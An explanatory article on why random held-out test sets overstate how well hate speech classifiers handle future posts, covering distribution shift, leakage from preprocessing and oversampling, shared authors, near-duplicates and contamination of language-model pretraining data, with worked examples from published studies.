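# Why held-out test sets overstate how well text classifiers handle future inputs: the case of hate speech detection

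## What a held-out test set measures and what it assumes

A text classifier is a program that assigns a category to a piece of writing, as a spam filter does with email. A hate speech classifier gives social media posts labels such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Platforms use these classifiers because human moderators cannot read everything, and researchers use them to estimate how much hate speech a site carries. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) defines hate speech as speech that attacks or stirs up hatred against a group, or a person as a member of it, because of a real or perceived identity such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation.

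A dictionary definition isn't enough to decide which posts meet that description, so developers rely on examples. They collect posts, pay people to label them, and set some aside as the held-out test set. They fit a statistical model to the rest, then run it on the test set and compare its output with the human labels. The score is a good estimate of how well the classifier will do on more posts of the same kind, but later posts often differ from those in the test set.

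### From posts to a score

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the best-known datasets. The researchers searched Twitter for words and phrases that internet users had reported as hateful, using a list compiled by the website Hatebase. The search led to 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets. The researchers then randomly sampled about 25,000 of the tweets that contained a term from the list. Three or more paid online workers labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and the majority choice became its label. Removing tweets without a majority left 24,802, of which the workers judged only 5% to be hate speech.

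The posts were therefore selected using a word list, and the labels treated as correct came from a particular group of workers applying a particular definition. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) used much the same method for 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. The researchers left out 919 of the posts because all three workers chose different labels. Agreement among the workers was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That was much higher than in some earlier hate speech datasets.

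A program then shuffles the posts and splits them into parts. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) divides HateXplain in the usual proportions, with 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, describe randomly sampled test sets as still the standard in language processing, although researchers had known for years that they give an incomplete picture.

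The test measures only agreement with the labels, and some of the labels are faulty. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a classifier disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those disagreements and found the label problematic in 335 of them. They did not review the other posts, so the count leaves out any bad labels that the classifier reproduced.

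Accuracy, the share of posts that get the right label, is the simplest way to turn such comparisons into a number. It works badly when one class is rare. *HateCheck* (2020) reduces Davidson and colleagues' three labels to two and counts 1,430 hateful tweets out of 24,783, or 5.8%. A program that never flags anything would be 94.2% accurate on that data. For this reason researchers usually report some of the following as well:

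- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful.
- Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which sits close to whichever is lower.
- Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

The program that never flags anything has an F1 of zero on the hateful class and about 97% on the non-hateful class, so its macro-F1 is about 49%.

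Most classifiers produce a number between 0 and 1, and a post counts as hateful if its number is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and reduces recall. Average precision summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the prevalence, which is the share of posts that are hateful. An average precision of 0.5 would therefore be much better than chance on the Davidson data, but no better than chance on a dataset that is half hateful.

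The choice of metric can change how well a classifier appears to perform. Davidson and colleagues' best classifier had an overall F1 of 0.90, but on the hate speech class its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, for an F1 of about 0.51. The overall F1 mostly reflects performance on tweets that were not hate speech.

### What the i.i.d. assumption buys

People usually expect performance on one batch of posts to predict performance on another because they assume that the data are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Under this assumption, every training, test and future post, together with its label, is a separate draw from the same probability distribution. This distribution, written P(x, y), is unknown, but it assigns a probability to every possible pair of a text x and a label y.

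Seldin (2025) explains in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* why the average error on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected error on new posts from the same distribution. The classifier was fitted without the test posts, so replacing one with a new post from that distribution would not change the classifier. With respect to the classifier, test posts and future posts are therefore interchangeable. The estimate may be too high or too low, but not systematically. The argument fails once developers use test scores to choose between classifiers, because the chosen classifier then depends on the test set.

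Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far off the estimate can be. Score each of the n test posts 1 if the classifier labels it correctly and 0 if not. Under the i.i.d. assumption these scores behave like n flips of a biased coin, where the bias is the true accuracy a. Write â for the measured accuracy. For any margin ε,

P(|â − a| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

To get 95% confidence, set the right-hand side equal to δ = 0.05 and solve for the margin:

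ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives a bound of this form for held-out data. With 2,000 test posts, the margin is √(ln(40)/4,000), or about 0.030, so measured accuracy lies within about 3 percentage points of true accuracy with at least 95% confidence. Halving the margin requires four times as many posts.

The formula contains nothing about the classifier, so a word list and a language model with billions of parameters get the same margin from the same 2,000 posts. Nobody needs to understand how either one works, which is a large part of why held-out testing became the default.

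The margin for accuracy is often smaller than Hoeffding's bound suggests because, as *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out, the bound is very loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. For a classifier with 90% accuracy on 2,000 posts, the normal approximation gives about 1.3 points either way. Recall has a wider margin because it is calculated only from the hateful posts. If 5.8% of the 2,000 posts are hateful, recall is based on 116 posts, and Hoeffding's margin grows to almost 13 points. F1 is not an average of per-post scores, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly.

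These margins cover only the error from random sampling, and they hold only for the distribution that supplied the test posts. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested image classifiers on a second set of 10,000 images, carefully collected to resemble the benchmark's original test set. Random sampling of that many images should move accuracy by at most about 1 point, but accuracy fell by much more. Hate speech researchers who take a classifier from one platform to another don't try to keep the distribution the same.

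### Independence and identical distribution

The i.i.d. assumption is that examples are independent and come from the same distribution. According to Seldin, if the examples are not independent, the measured error may approach the true error more slowly than the theorems guarantee as the test set grows, or may never approach it. If the new data come from another distribution, the test set measures error on the old distribution instead of the new one.

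The formula for the margin of error assumes that test posts are independent. If 2,000 test posts were really 200 posts, each copied ten times, the classifier would give the same answer to every copy, and the test would yield only 200 independent results. The correct margin would be nearly 10 points, not the 3 that the formula gives for n = 2,000. Real datasets have milder versions of this problem. One widely used set of Reddit comments, which Züfle and colleagues describe, consists of conversations of up to 20 comments, and each annotator labelled whole conversations. Comments in one conversation share a topic, an annotator's habits and often authors. A random split can also put parts of one conversation in both the training and test sets. This is a form of leakage, meaning that information about the test examples reaches the model during training.

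No way of splitting an existing dataset can guarantee that future inputs will come from the same distribution, though shuffling can make this seem assured. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the example of a collection of handwritten digits gathered from different writers under different conditions. A later, more popular version mixed the writers evenly between the training and test sets, which made the two sets more similar but removed the evidence of how performance varies from writer to writer. They write that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". Seldin generally recommends shuffling before splitting, but not when the order carries information, as with product reviews sorted by date.

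Using a classifier can also change the data distribution. Seldin gives the example of a program that predicts network congestion. Once operators reroute traffic in response, its predictions are no longer true. Similarly, when a platform uses a classifier to remove hate speech, users whose posts keep disappearing have a reason to try other spellings.

### Three ways for a distribution to change

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of later inputs. To sort the possibilities, it helps to break P(x, y) into factors. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out the two equivalent ways of doing so:

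P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The first reading starts with a text and gives the probability of each label for it, while the second starts with a class and draws a text from it. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines each of the three standard kinds of shift, in its pure form, as a change in one of the two factors in a reading while the other stays fixed.

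In covariate shift, the distribution of texts, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label for a given text, P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose the training posts were mostly about race, and then an election fills the platform with previously rare posts about migrants, which annotators label by the same standard. A classifier that was right about every possible text would remain just as accurate. Real classifiers are approximations that fit most closely the kinds of posts most common in training, so they can become less accurate when the mix changes.

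In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. If a platform bans half of its hateful accounts at random, hateful posts become rarer, but the remaining ones resemble those removed. Class proportions differ between real sources. *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists a hateful share of 43% in a dataset from Gab, 24% in a companion dataset from Reddit, and 6% in the Davidson tweets. These differences are not pure label shift, because hateful posts on Gab surely differ from those on Reddit in content as well as frequency.

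Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the correct label for a given text changes or annotators label it differently. Davidson and colleagues found that their workers tended to label sexist tweets as offensive rather than hateful. In another widely used Twitter dataset, by Waseem and Hovy, sexism is one of the labels that researchers count as hateful. The same sexist tweet could therefore be a negative example in one dataset and a positive example in the other, and a classifier that uses only the text could not get both right.

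These categories are less distinct in practice than in their formulas. Whether a slur is hateful can depend on who is speaking to whom, which the text may not reveal. If the mix of speakers changes, the probability that a given sentence is hateful also changes, even though the definition of hate speech stays the same. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that ignoring such hidden variables can make estimates of performance on new data too optimistic.

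### A keyword classifier on two sets of posts

An invented example shows how much can go wrong even when the testing procedure has no errors. In a dataset of 1,000 posts, 500 contain a certain keyword, and 450 of those are hateful. Of the 500 posts without it, 50 are hateful. The classifier flags every post that contains the keyword and no others. It is right about 450 hateful posts and 450 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 90%. Precision and recall on the hateful class are both 450 out of 500, so F1 is also 90%. A random test set drawn from this dataset would give roughly these figures, and a larger one would give them more exactly.

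The rule is now applied to a platform where 10% of posts contain the word. Of those posts, 40% are hateful, as are 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 posts, the rule flags 100, of which 40 are hateful, and misses the 45 hateful posts among the other 900. Accuracy is (40 + 855) / 1,000, or 89.5%, almost the same as before. But precision is 40% and recall is 40 out of 85, or 47%, so F1 has fallen from 90% to about 43%. A program that flagged nothing would now have higher accuracy, at 91.5%.

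Two shifts could have caused this. The share of posts with the keyword fell from 50% to 10%, and the prevalence of hate speech fell from 50% to 8.5%. To separate their effects, the table adds two hypothetical platforms to the real comparison, one where only the share of posts with the keyword changes and one where only the prevalence of hate speech changes.

| | Posts with keyword | Hateful, with keyword | Hateful, without | Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
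|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Covariate shift alone | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| Label shift alone | 17% | 46% | 1% | 8.5% | 90% | 46% | 90% | 60% |
| Platform | 10% | 40% | 5% | 8.5% | 89.5% | 40% | 47% | 43% |

Covariate shift alone lowers recall, because more of the hate speech now lacks the keyword. Label shift alone lowers precision, because hateful posts are rarer, even if the classifier flags the same share of each class as before. Both recall and precision fall on the platform, and neither shift alone can explain this. Under covariate shift alone, 90% of posts with the keyword would still be hateful, but only 40% are. Under label shift alone, 90% of hateful posts would still contain the keyword, but only 47% do.

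This is also a concept shift if the keyword is the only input, because a post containing the word now has a different probability of being hateful. But the change would be entirely covariate shift if the input were the full text and each text kept the same label in both places. For example, the keyword posts in the dataset may have been mostly insults, while those on the platform are mostly song lyrics and banter between friends. Davidson and colleagues found both lyrics and banter among the tweets their classifier wrongly marked as hateful. The keyword classifier would do worse on the platform because it can't distinguish these posts from insults that contain the same word.

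Unlabelled posts from the platform would not show which kind of shift has occurred. An observer who knows only that 10% of posts contain the keyword will calculate that 18% of posts are hate speech if they assume covariate shift. If they assume label shift, they will calculate zero, because 10% of harmless posts in the dataset contained the keyword and a platform with no hate speech would therefore show the same figure. The true prevalence is 8.5%. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a type of shift that includes both, and notes criticism that the pure forms are insufficient for common tasks.

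### Why the error usually runs towards optimism

Scores tend to fall under distribution shift because of how classifiers are trained, although nothing in the definition of shift requires it. Training searches many possible rules for one that does well on the training distribution, and nothing in the search favours rules that would also do well elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The program learns to recognise grass, and then fails on a cow at the beach. A feature that predicts the label in one dataset but not in general is called a shortcut, and the keyword is another example. A random split leaves the shortcut intact in the test set, so a classifier that relies on it can still score well there.

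A→B denotes the score of a classifier trained on data from source A and tested on data from source B. If training always found the best available rule for its own source, A→B could not exceed B→B, and B→A could not exceed A→A. The sum of the two cross-source scores therefore could not exceed the sum of the two held-out scores. Averaged over both directions, held-out scores would either match or overstate cross-source scores.

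A model can also score higher on a new source than on its own held-out test set. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, use invented scores to illustrate both a drop and a rise. In the first case, a model scores 90 on its own source and 75 on a second one. A model trained on the second source would score only 80 there, so 10 of the 15 points lost reflect harder material and 5 reflect the change of source. In the reverse case, a model scores 70 on its own difficult source and 85 on an easier one, so its held-out score was too pessimistic. The model is still 5 points below the 90 that a model trained on the easier source would reach, but a reader couldn't tell this from the rise alone.

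A hate speech classifier could plausibly face easier material in use than in its test set. Three quarters of the Davidson tweets are offensive but not hateful, and these are the posts a classifier is most likely to get wrong. An ordinary feed has many more posts about topics like football and the weather, so accuracy there could well be higher.

Calderon and colleagues also measured the effect across more than 14,000 shifts between domains, using 21 models and seven language tasks, none of which was hate speech detection. Large fine-tuned models (general language models trained further on labelled examples) almost always had lower average scores on other domains than on their home domain, but the size of the drop varied widely. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 95.8 to 92.8 in judging whether reviews were positive, from 73.3 to 49.4 in a finer-grained version of that task, and from 82.0 to 81.7 in answering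 questions. They also found that a large drop was often due more to a harder target domain than to a failure to generalise.

To rule out differences in difficulty, researchers can keep the test posts fixed and vary the training data. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of data that change over the years, tested models on the same late examples after training them either on earlier data only or on data from all periods. The scores differed widely between the two on every task, and the difficulty of the late examples cannot explain that difference.

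These results come from models that are now several years old, but newer papers report the same pattern. In *xList-Hate* (2026), hate speech classifiers with ordinary supervised training did well when training and test data were closely matched, but the smaller, older type of language model did much worse when style, target group or definition changed. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) finds the same pattern in a related task, telling machine-written text from human writing. A plain fine-tuned model matched or beat specialised detectors on the benchmark it was trained on but did worse on others, and training on several benchmarks together did not fully fix the problem.

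Many researchers and platforms now prompt a large language model to label posts instead of training a classifier. Because the model has not been fitted to the shortcuts in one hate speech dataset, there is less reason to expect its test score to be inflated. But its labels may still reflect a different definition of hate speech from the benchmark's. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four of these models and found that all four failed on the same item 9.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The shared failures clustered on abuse of individuals, which the models tended to label as hate speech and the benchmark did not. The same answers would have scored higher on a benchmark that counted such abuse as hate speech.

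## Authors, duplicates and preprocessing that connect the training and test sets

When test posts are not independent of the training posts, a classifier can do well by remembering what it has seen, so its held-out score can be too high even for future posts of the same kind as the training data. The best-documented case involves a dataset of about 16,000 tweets, labelled sexist, racist or neither, that Waseem and Hovy released in 2016. Badjatiya and colleagues reported an F1 score of 93% on it in 2017, and Agrawal and Awekar reported 94% in 2018. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, set out to try the two systems on other data. When they read the code, they found that both teams had let information about the test tweets into training.

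Both systems used LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. Arango and colleagues could still retrieve 14,949 of the tweets from Twitter, 4,839 of them hateful. They ran the code as published and got macro-F1 scores of 93.1 and 94.5, almost the same as the original results.

### Word vectors learned from the test tweets

Badjatiya and colleagues' system works in two steps. First, a network learns to classify the tweets and, in the process, learns an embedding, a list of 200 numbers, for each word. The system then averages the embeddings of the words in each tweet and trains a second classifier, made of decision trees, on those averages. The team held out test tweets from the second step but not the first, so the network learned its embeddings from all the tweets in the dataset and their labels.

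Suppose a rare word occurs in only one tweet, which is labeled "sexist". Training shifts that word's embedding to make the network more likely to predict "sexist". If the tweet is then put in the test set, the average of its word embeddings already contains information about its label.

Arango and colleagues repeated the experiment with embeddings learned only from the training tweets. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Macro-F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1. Recall on sexist tweets, the share of them that the system detected, fell from 87.5% to 47.8%.

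The original paper's description of the method did not reveal the problem. Gröndahl and colleagues had reported in 2018 that they could not reproduce the result, as Yin and Zubiaga note. The same mistake is possible with any preprocessing step that learns from labelled data, such as choosing which words to use as features. Developers avoid it by splitting the data into training and test sets before that step.

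### Copies made before the split

Agrawal and Awekar's error came from how they oversampled. Developers commonly repeat examples of a rare class so that the classifier gives them more weight in training. Agrawal and Awekar put three copies of each hateful tweet into the dataset before splitting it, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. When Arango and colleagues split the dataset first and copied only the training tweets, macro-F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

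They illustrate the leak with an imaginary classifier that only memorises. It flags a test tweet if the same tweet is in the training set, and passes it otherwise. Say that each copy has a probability p = 0.15 of landing in the test set, and that only hateful tweets have copies. A hateful tweet then has copies on both sides if one copy goes to the test set and two to training, or the reverse:

3p(1 − p)² + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p(1 − p) = 0.3825

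Arango and colleagues take this 38% as the memorising classifier's recall. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, they calculate an F1 of 55% on the hateful class and 76% on the harmless class, for an average of 66%.

The 38% figure understates the leak because it is a share of all the original hateful tweets, most of which have no copy in the test set. Recall is measured only on the hateful posts in the test set. If one copy of a tweet is in the test set, the chance that the other two copies are also there is p² = 0.15² = 2.25%, so the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is 97.75%. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 original tweets, rounded to whole numbers.

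| Copies in test set | Copies in training set | Original tweets | Resulting test posts | Twin in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 614 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 325 | 325 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 57 | 115 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 | No |

Of the 450 hateful posts in the test set, 440 have a duplicate in the training set. The memorising classifier would therefore score an F1 of almost 99% on both classes, higher than the score Agrawal and Awekar published. In ten-fold cross-validation, where p is 0.1, 99% of the hateful test posts would have a duplicate in the training set.

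The real system's results fit this calculation. Its recall was 96.0% on racist tweets and 97.0% on sexist ones with the leak, and 81.3% and 77.4% without it.

Memorisation accounts for only part of the 15-point fall. Tripling the hateful tweets also raised their share of the test set from 32% to 59%, which improves precision on the hateful classes even without a leak. Applying the corrected system's error rates to the tripled test set gives a macro-F1 of roughly 83. By that estimate, about 3 points came from the change in class proportions and the other 12 from the leak.

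### Two authors and most of the hate

The corrected scores of 73.1 and 79.6 still come from random splits, which can put tweets by the same person in both the training and test sets. Only 1,590 people wrote the tweets in this dataset. Eight people wrote all the racist tweets, and one of the eight wrote 96% of them. Another person wrote 44% of the sexist tweets. Together, these two people wrote 65% of the hateful tweets.

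The oversampling formula also applies here. If k related posts are split at random, a test post from that group has at least one related post in the training set with probability 1 − p^(k−1), where p is the fraction of posts in the test set. For an author with hundreds of tweets, this is practically certain. A classifier can then learn the author's favourite phrases, hashtags and opponents, and use them to label the author's other tweets.

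Arango and colleagues calculate the score of a program that ignores the text of tweets and recognises only these two people. It would label every tweet by one of them racist, every tweet by the other sexist, and all other tweets harmless. They put its F1 at 87%, whether micro- or macro-averaged. The class counts in the dataset give 87% if larger classes get more weight, but about 84% for macro-F1. Either way, the program would outscore both corrected systems.

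To remove this advantage, they divided the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets. They also reduced the labels to hateful and not hateful. Averaged over three such divisions, macro-F1 was 43.9 for Badjatiya and colleagues' system and 34.9 for Agrawal and Awekar's. The first detected 15.4% of the hateful tweets and the second detected 3.5%.

These divisions made the test unusually hard. All three put the most prolific racist author in the training set, so the systems had to learn to recognize racism almost entirely from one person's tweets. In one division, at most four people wrote all the hateful training tweets, and hundreds of others wrote the hateful test tweets. In the other two, 59% and 66% of the test tweets were hateful, compared with 27% of the training tweets, which lowers macro-F1 for systems that rarely flag anything. Those two also left only 71% and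 72% of the hateful tweets for training, although the paper gives a minimum of 85% for each class. Recall doesn't depend on the class proportions in the test set, so it is better evidence here than macro-F1.

*You Are What You Tweet* (Chaudhry and Lease, 2020) later found a smaller effect. It tested the corrected version of Badjatiya and colleagues' system with ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the same tweets once at random and once by author. Only 10,103 of the Waseem and Hovy tweets were still on Twitter by then, and just six of those were racist, so the task was to tell sexist tweets from harmless ones. Macro-F1 was 80.3 with random splits and 61.1 with author splits.

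On the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected, the two scores were 69.9 and 68.8. Those tweets have few authors too, 741 for the 18,027 that Chaudhry and Lease could find. But 566 of those authors wrote the 1,118 hateful tweets, about two each, so a classifier gains little from recognizing who wrote a hateful tweet. Shared authors therefore don't always inflate a score much. The risk is greatest when a few people wrote most of one class.

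### Limiting the most prolific authors

Arango and colleagues also tried to repair the dataset. They kept at most 250 tweets per author in each class, which left 5,576 tweets, and added the hateful tweets from the Davidson data to bring in more authors. The new dataset had 7,006 tweets, of which 2,920 were hateful. With no author appearing in both the training and test sets, the two systems now had macro-F1 scores of 78.4 and 75.8.

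They then tested both systems on 9,000 tweets about immigrants and women, 42% of them hateful, from the 2019 HatEval competition. The table compares the results of training on the original and the repaired data. The shares of tweets flagged follow from the published precision and recall, and the last row shows what a program that flags every tweet would score.

| System | Training data | Flagged | Precision | Recall | F1, hateful | Macro-F1 |
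|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya and colleagues | Original | 8% | 69.1 | 12.5 | 21.1 | 47.5 |
| Badjatiya and colleagues | Repaired | 60% | 44.8 | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| Agrawal and Awekar | Original | 9% | 59.5 | 13.2 | 21.6 | 47.2 |
| Agrawal and Awekar | Repaired | 76% | 48.4 | 87.3 | 62.3 | 54.1 |
| Flag everything | – | 100% | 42.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 29.6 |

Arango and colleagues stress that F1 on the hateful class rose even though the systems had half as many training tweets. But most of that rise came from flagging far more posts. After the repair, one system still had a lower F1 on hateful tweets than a program that flags everything, and the other scored only 3 points higher than that program. Macro-F1 improved by 4 and 7 points, a real but modest gain. The experiment also can't show that the better mix of authors caused the improvement, because the repair added a second source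 of hate speech and raised the hateful share of the training data from 32% to 42%.

### When to separate authors

Splitting the data by author also changes the topics in the training set. Someone who posts 1,300 sexist tweets keeps returning to the same topics, so removing that person's tweets removes many of those topics too. The classifier's score may therefore have fallen from 80.3 to 61.1 because it had learned the authors' topics rather than how to recognise the authors themselves. To find out which, we would need to test it on new authors writing about the same topics.

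There is also a case for letting authors recur, because a platform's classifier will receive posts from many of the same people again. Chaudhry and Lease argue that these people's past behaviour is useful evidence, and they gave the classifier up to 20 recent tweets by the author of each post. On the Waseem and Hovy data, this raised macro-F1 from 80.3 to 87.6 with random splits, but only from 61.1 to 63.6 when the test authors were new. The gains may be somewhat overstated, since the added tweets could include some written after the post being classified, which a working system would not have. Chaudhry and Lease distinguish this deliberate use of an author's history from a random split, where the classifier learns about whichever authors happen to be in the training set.

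The right way to split the data depends on who will write the posts the classifier will be used on. In Chaudhry and Lease's test without author histories, recall on sexist tweets was 65.6% with random splits and 33.2% with new authors. If the first figure is roughly the recall for familiar authors, meaning those in the training data, a platform where familiar authors write nine tenths of the sexist posts could expect recall of about 62%. A research group that applies the same classifier to a population where familiar authors write one tenth of them could expect about 36%. Recall would fall towards the lower figure on a platform that bans the people it catches, unless they return under new names and write as they did before.

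Researchers often can't split data by author because many datasets omit the authors' identities. The public version of the Davidson data contains only text and labels, though Davidson's team supplied author information on request. The HatEval organisers declined a similar request from Arango and colleagues, citing privacy law and their view that hate speech detection should focus on language, not users. Arango and colleagues reply that dataset creators should at least disclose whether a large share of the messages comes from the same people.

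### Near-duplicates and conversations

Related posts can also have different authors, because people on social media repeat each other and automated accounts post the same text repeatedly. In *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found exact copies of posts in 18 of 20 widely used social media datasets. They then replaced user names and links with placeholders and compared posts by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Removing posts that were too similar left 79% of the Waseem and Hovy data and 91% of HatEval. Datasets collected with search keywords tended to have the most repetition.

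To measure how duplicates affect scores, Mu and colleagues kept each test set fixed and removed duplicates and near-duplicates of its examples from the training set. They used BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets.

| Dataset | F1, original | F1, exact copies removed | F1, near-duplicates also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 84.2 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| HatEval | 78.2 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
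| Twitter 16 (rumours) | 62.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 |

The effect on hate speech was small despite all the repetition, and the HatEval score even rose, possibly because some copies had conflicting labels. The score on Twitter 16, where the task is to judge whether rumours are true, fell by almost 20 points. One likely reason is that a tweet's wording rarely reveals whether a rumour is true, so a classifier can hardly get the answer unless it was trained on a near-copy, whereas a hateful tweet usually contains the evidence for its label. Twitter 16 also has only 818 tweets, so removing training posts may itself have lowered the score.

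Removing duplicates does not prevent posts by the same author from appearing in both the training and test sets. The score of 83.0 on the Waseem and Hovy data comes from a split that still allowed posts by the two prolific authors in both sets.

Posts in the same conversation, such as those in the Reddit dataset mentioned earlier, are connected even if they have no wording in common. If a random split puts 20% of the comments in the test set, then for any test comment from a five-comment conversation, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the other four comments is in the training set. Keeping each conversation entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set prevents this. Mu and colleagues recommend a similar approach for testing rumour detection, in which whole news events are held out. Removing every connection is rarely possible, though, because the same author can post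 in dozens of conversations and hundreds of authors can repeat the same slogan.

### Language models that may have read the test posts

Prompting a large language model to label posts requires no train-test split, but the test posts may already be in the text the model was pre-trained on. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) cites an analysis that found test sets in C4, a widely used collection of web text, after a crawler had copied them from the code-sharing site GitHub. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), newly released test sets also spread quickly to other repositories, forums and derived datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of later models' training data.

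It matters whether a model has seen only the posts or also their labels. The Davidson dataset puts each tweet next to its label, so a crawler that copies the file collects both. Waseem and Hovy released only labels and tweet IDs, so a copy of their file contains no tweets. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained a single model on 36 combined English hate speech datasets. They think it highly likely that language models have already seen the text of many of these posts, because most come from public social media. They find exposure to the labels harder to assess, and they did not measure exposure to either the text or the labels.

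Overlap with pre-training data is hard to measure for hate speech test sets. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four pre-training collections for the test examples of 82 datasets. In one collection, RedPajama, the share found ranged from none for many datasets to 100% for one reasoning test. The search mostly covered tasks that combine two or more texts, such as a pair of sentences to compare, because finding them together in one document suggests that they came from the dataset. A single tweet could be in the collection simply because someone posted it, so finding it there wouldn't show that the model was trained on the test set.

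It is also hard to tell from a model whether its training data included the test texts. Many methods look for signs that a text is unusually predictable to the model, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations of modern models in which seen and unseen texts were difficult to tell apart.

Experiments on other tasks show how much training on test examples can affect scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six mathematics and science tests averaged 53.3% on those tests, against 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. This was close to a worst case, since the model saw the questions repeatedly and late in training. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that a model could forget even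 examples it had seen 144 times if it was trained on more than about five times the data that a standard rule recommends for its size. Many modern models exceed that threshold.

Paraphrases of test items can also leak into training data, and a filter that removes only exact copies would miss them. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found reworded versions of reasoning-test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. Training on reworded versions of some questions could also raise scores on the test's other questions, while scores on related tests mostly stayed the same.

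Edman and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT5-mini to label the hate speech dataset HateXplain, whose labels have been public for years, and it had a macro-F1 of 40.8. Their own model, trained on HateXplain's training set among others, reached 69.5. GPT5-mini's low score is some indirect evidence that it did not use memorised test labels, because a model that did would have scored much higher. Seeing the posts without their labels may still have helped GPT5-mini a little, and other models may have memorised more.

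## Tests on a different hate speech dataset

Removing duplicates and separating authors doesn't make a dataset representative of future posts, because hate speech is rare and researchers have to search for it. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive. At 1%, finding 5,000 abusive examples would require labeling about half a million random tweets. Most teams instead search for keywords, pick topics that attract hostility, or collect posts by users with a history of abuse. This yields more hate speech than a random sample would, but a word that predicts hate speech among the search results may predict nothing elsewhere. A random split can't reveal this problem, because the training and test posts come from the same search, but a test on a dataset that other people collected differently often can.

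### Search terms and topics

Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets of abusive language, a broader category than hate speech, and merged each dataset's labels into "abusive" and "not abusive". Three of the datasets (Kaggle, Founta and Razavi) began as random samples. Their creators then raised the share of abuse, for instance by adding comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The other three (Warner, Kumar, and the Waseem and Hovy tweets) largely cover topics that their creators chose.

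The researchers ran FastText, a simple and fast classifier, on each dataset with ten-fold cross-validation. They expected it to do best where most abusive posts contain openly abusive words, because those are easy to learn. Macro-F1 was 88.2 on Kaggle, where 77% of abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive terms, and 70.4 on Kumar, where 33% did. The Waseem and Hovy tweets were an exception, with a macro-F1 of 80.5 even though only 44% of the abusive tweets contained a listed word.

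To find out why, the researchers ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares the rate of abuse among posts containing a word w with the rate in the whole dataset:

PMI(w, abusive) = log( P(abusive | w) / P(abusive) )

In the Founta data, which also come from Twitter, the top ten words were swear words, slurs and insults. In the Waseem and Hovy data, the top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". The original search had returned many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, and few ordinary tweets about football to balance them.

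Wiegand and colleagues then trained FastText on the Waseem and Hovy data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were. At least 325 of the 350 flags were therefore wrong.

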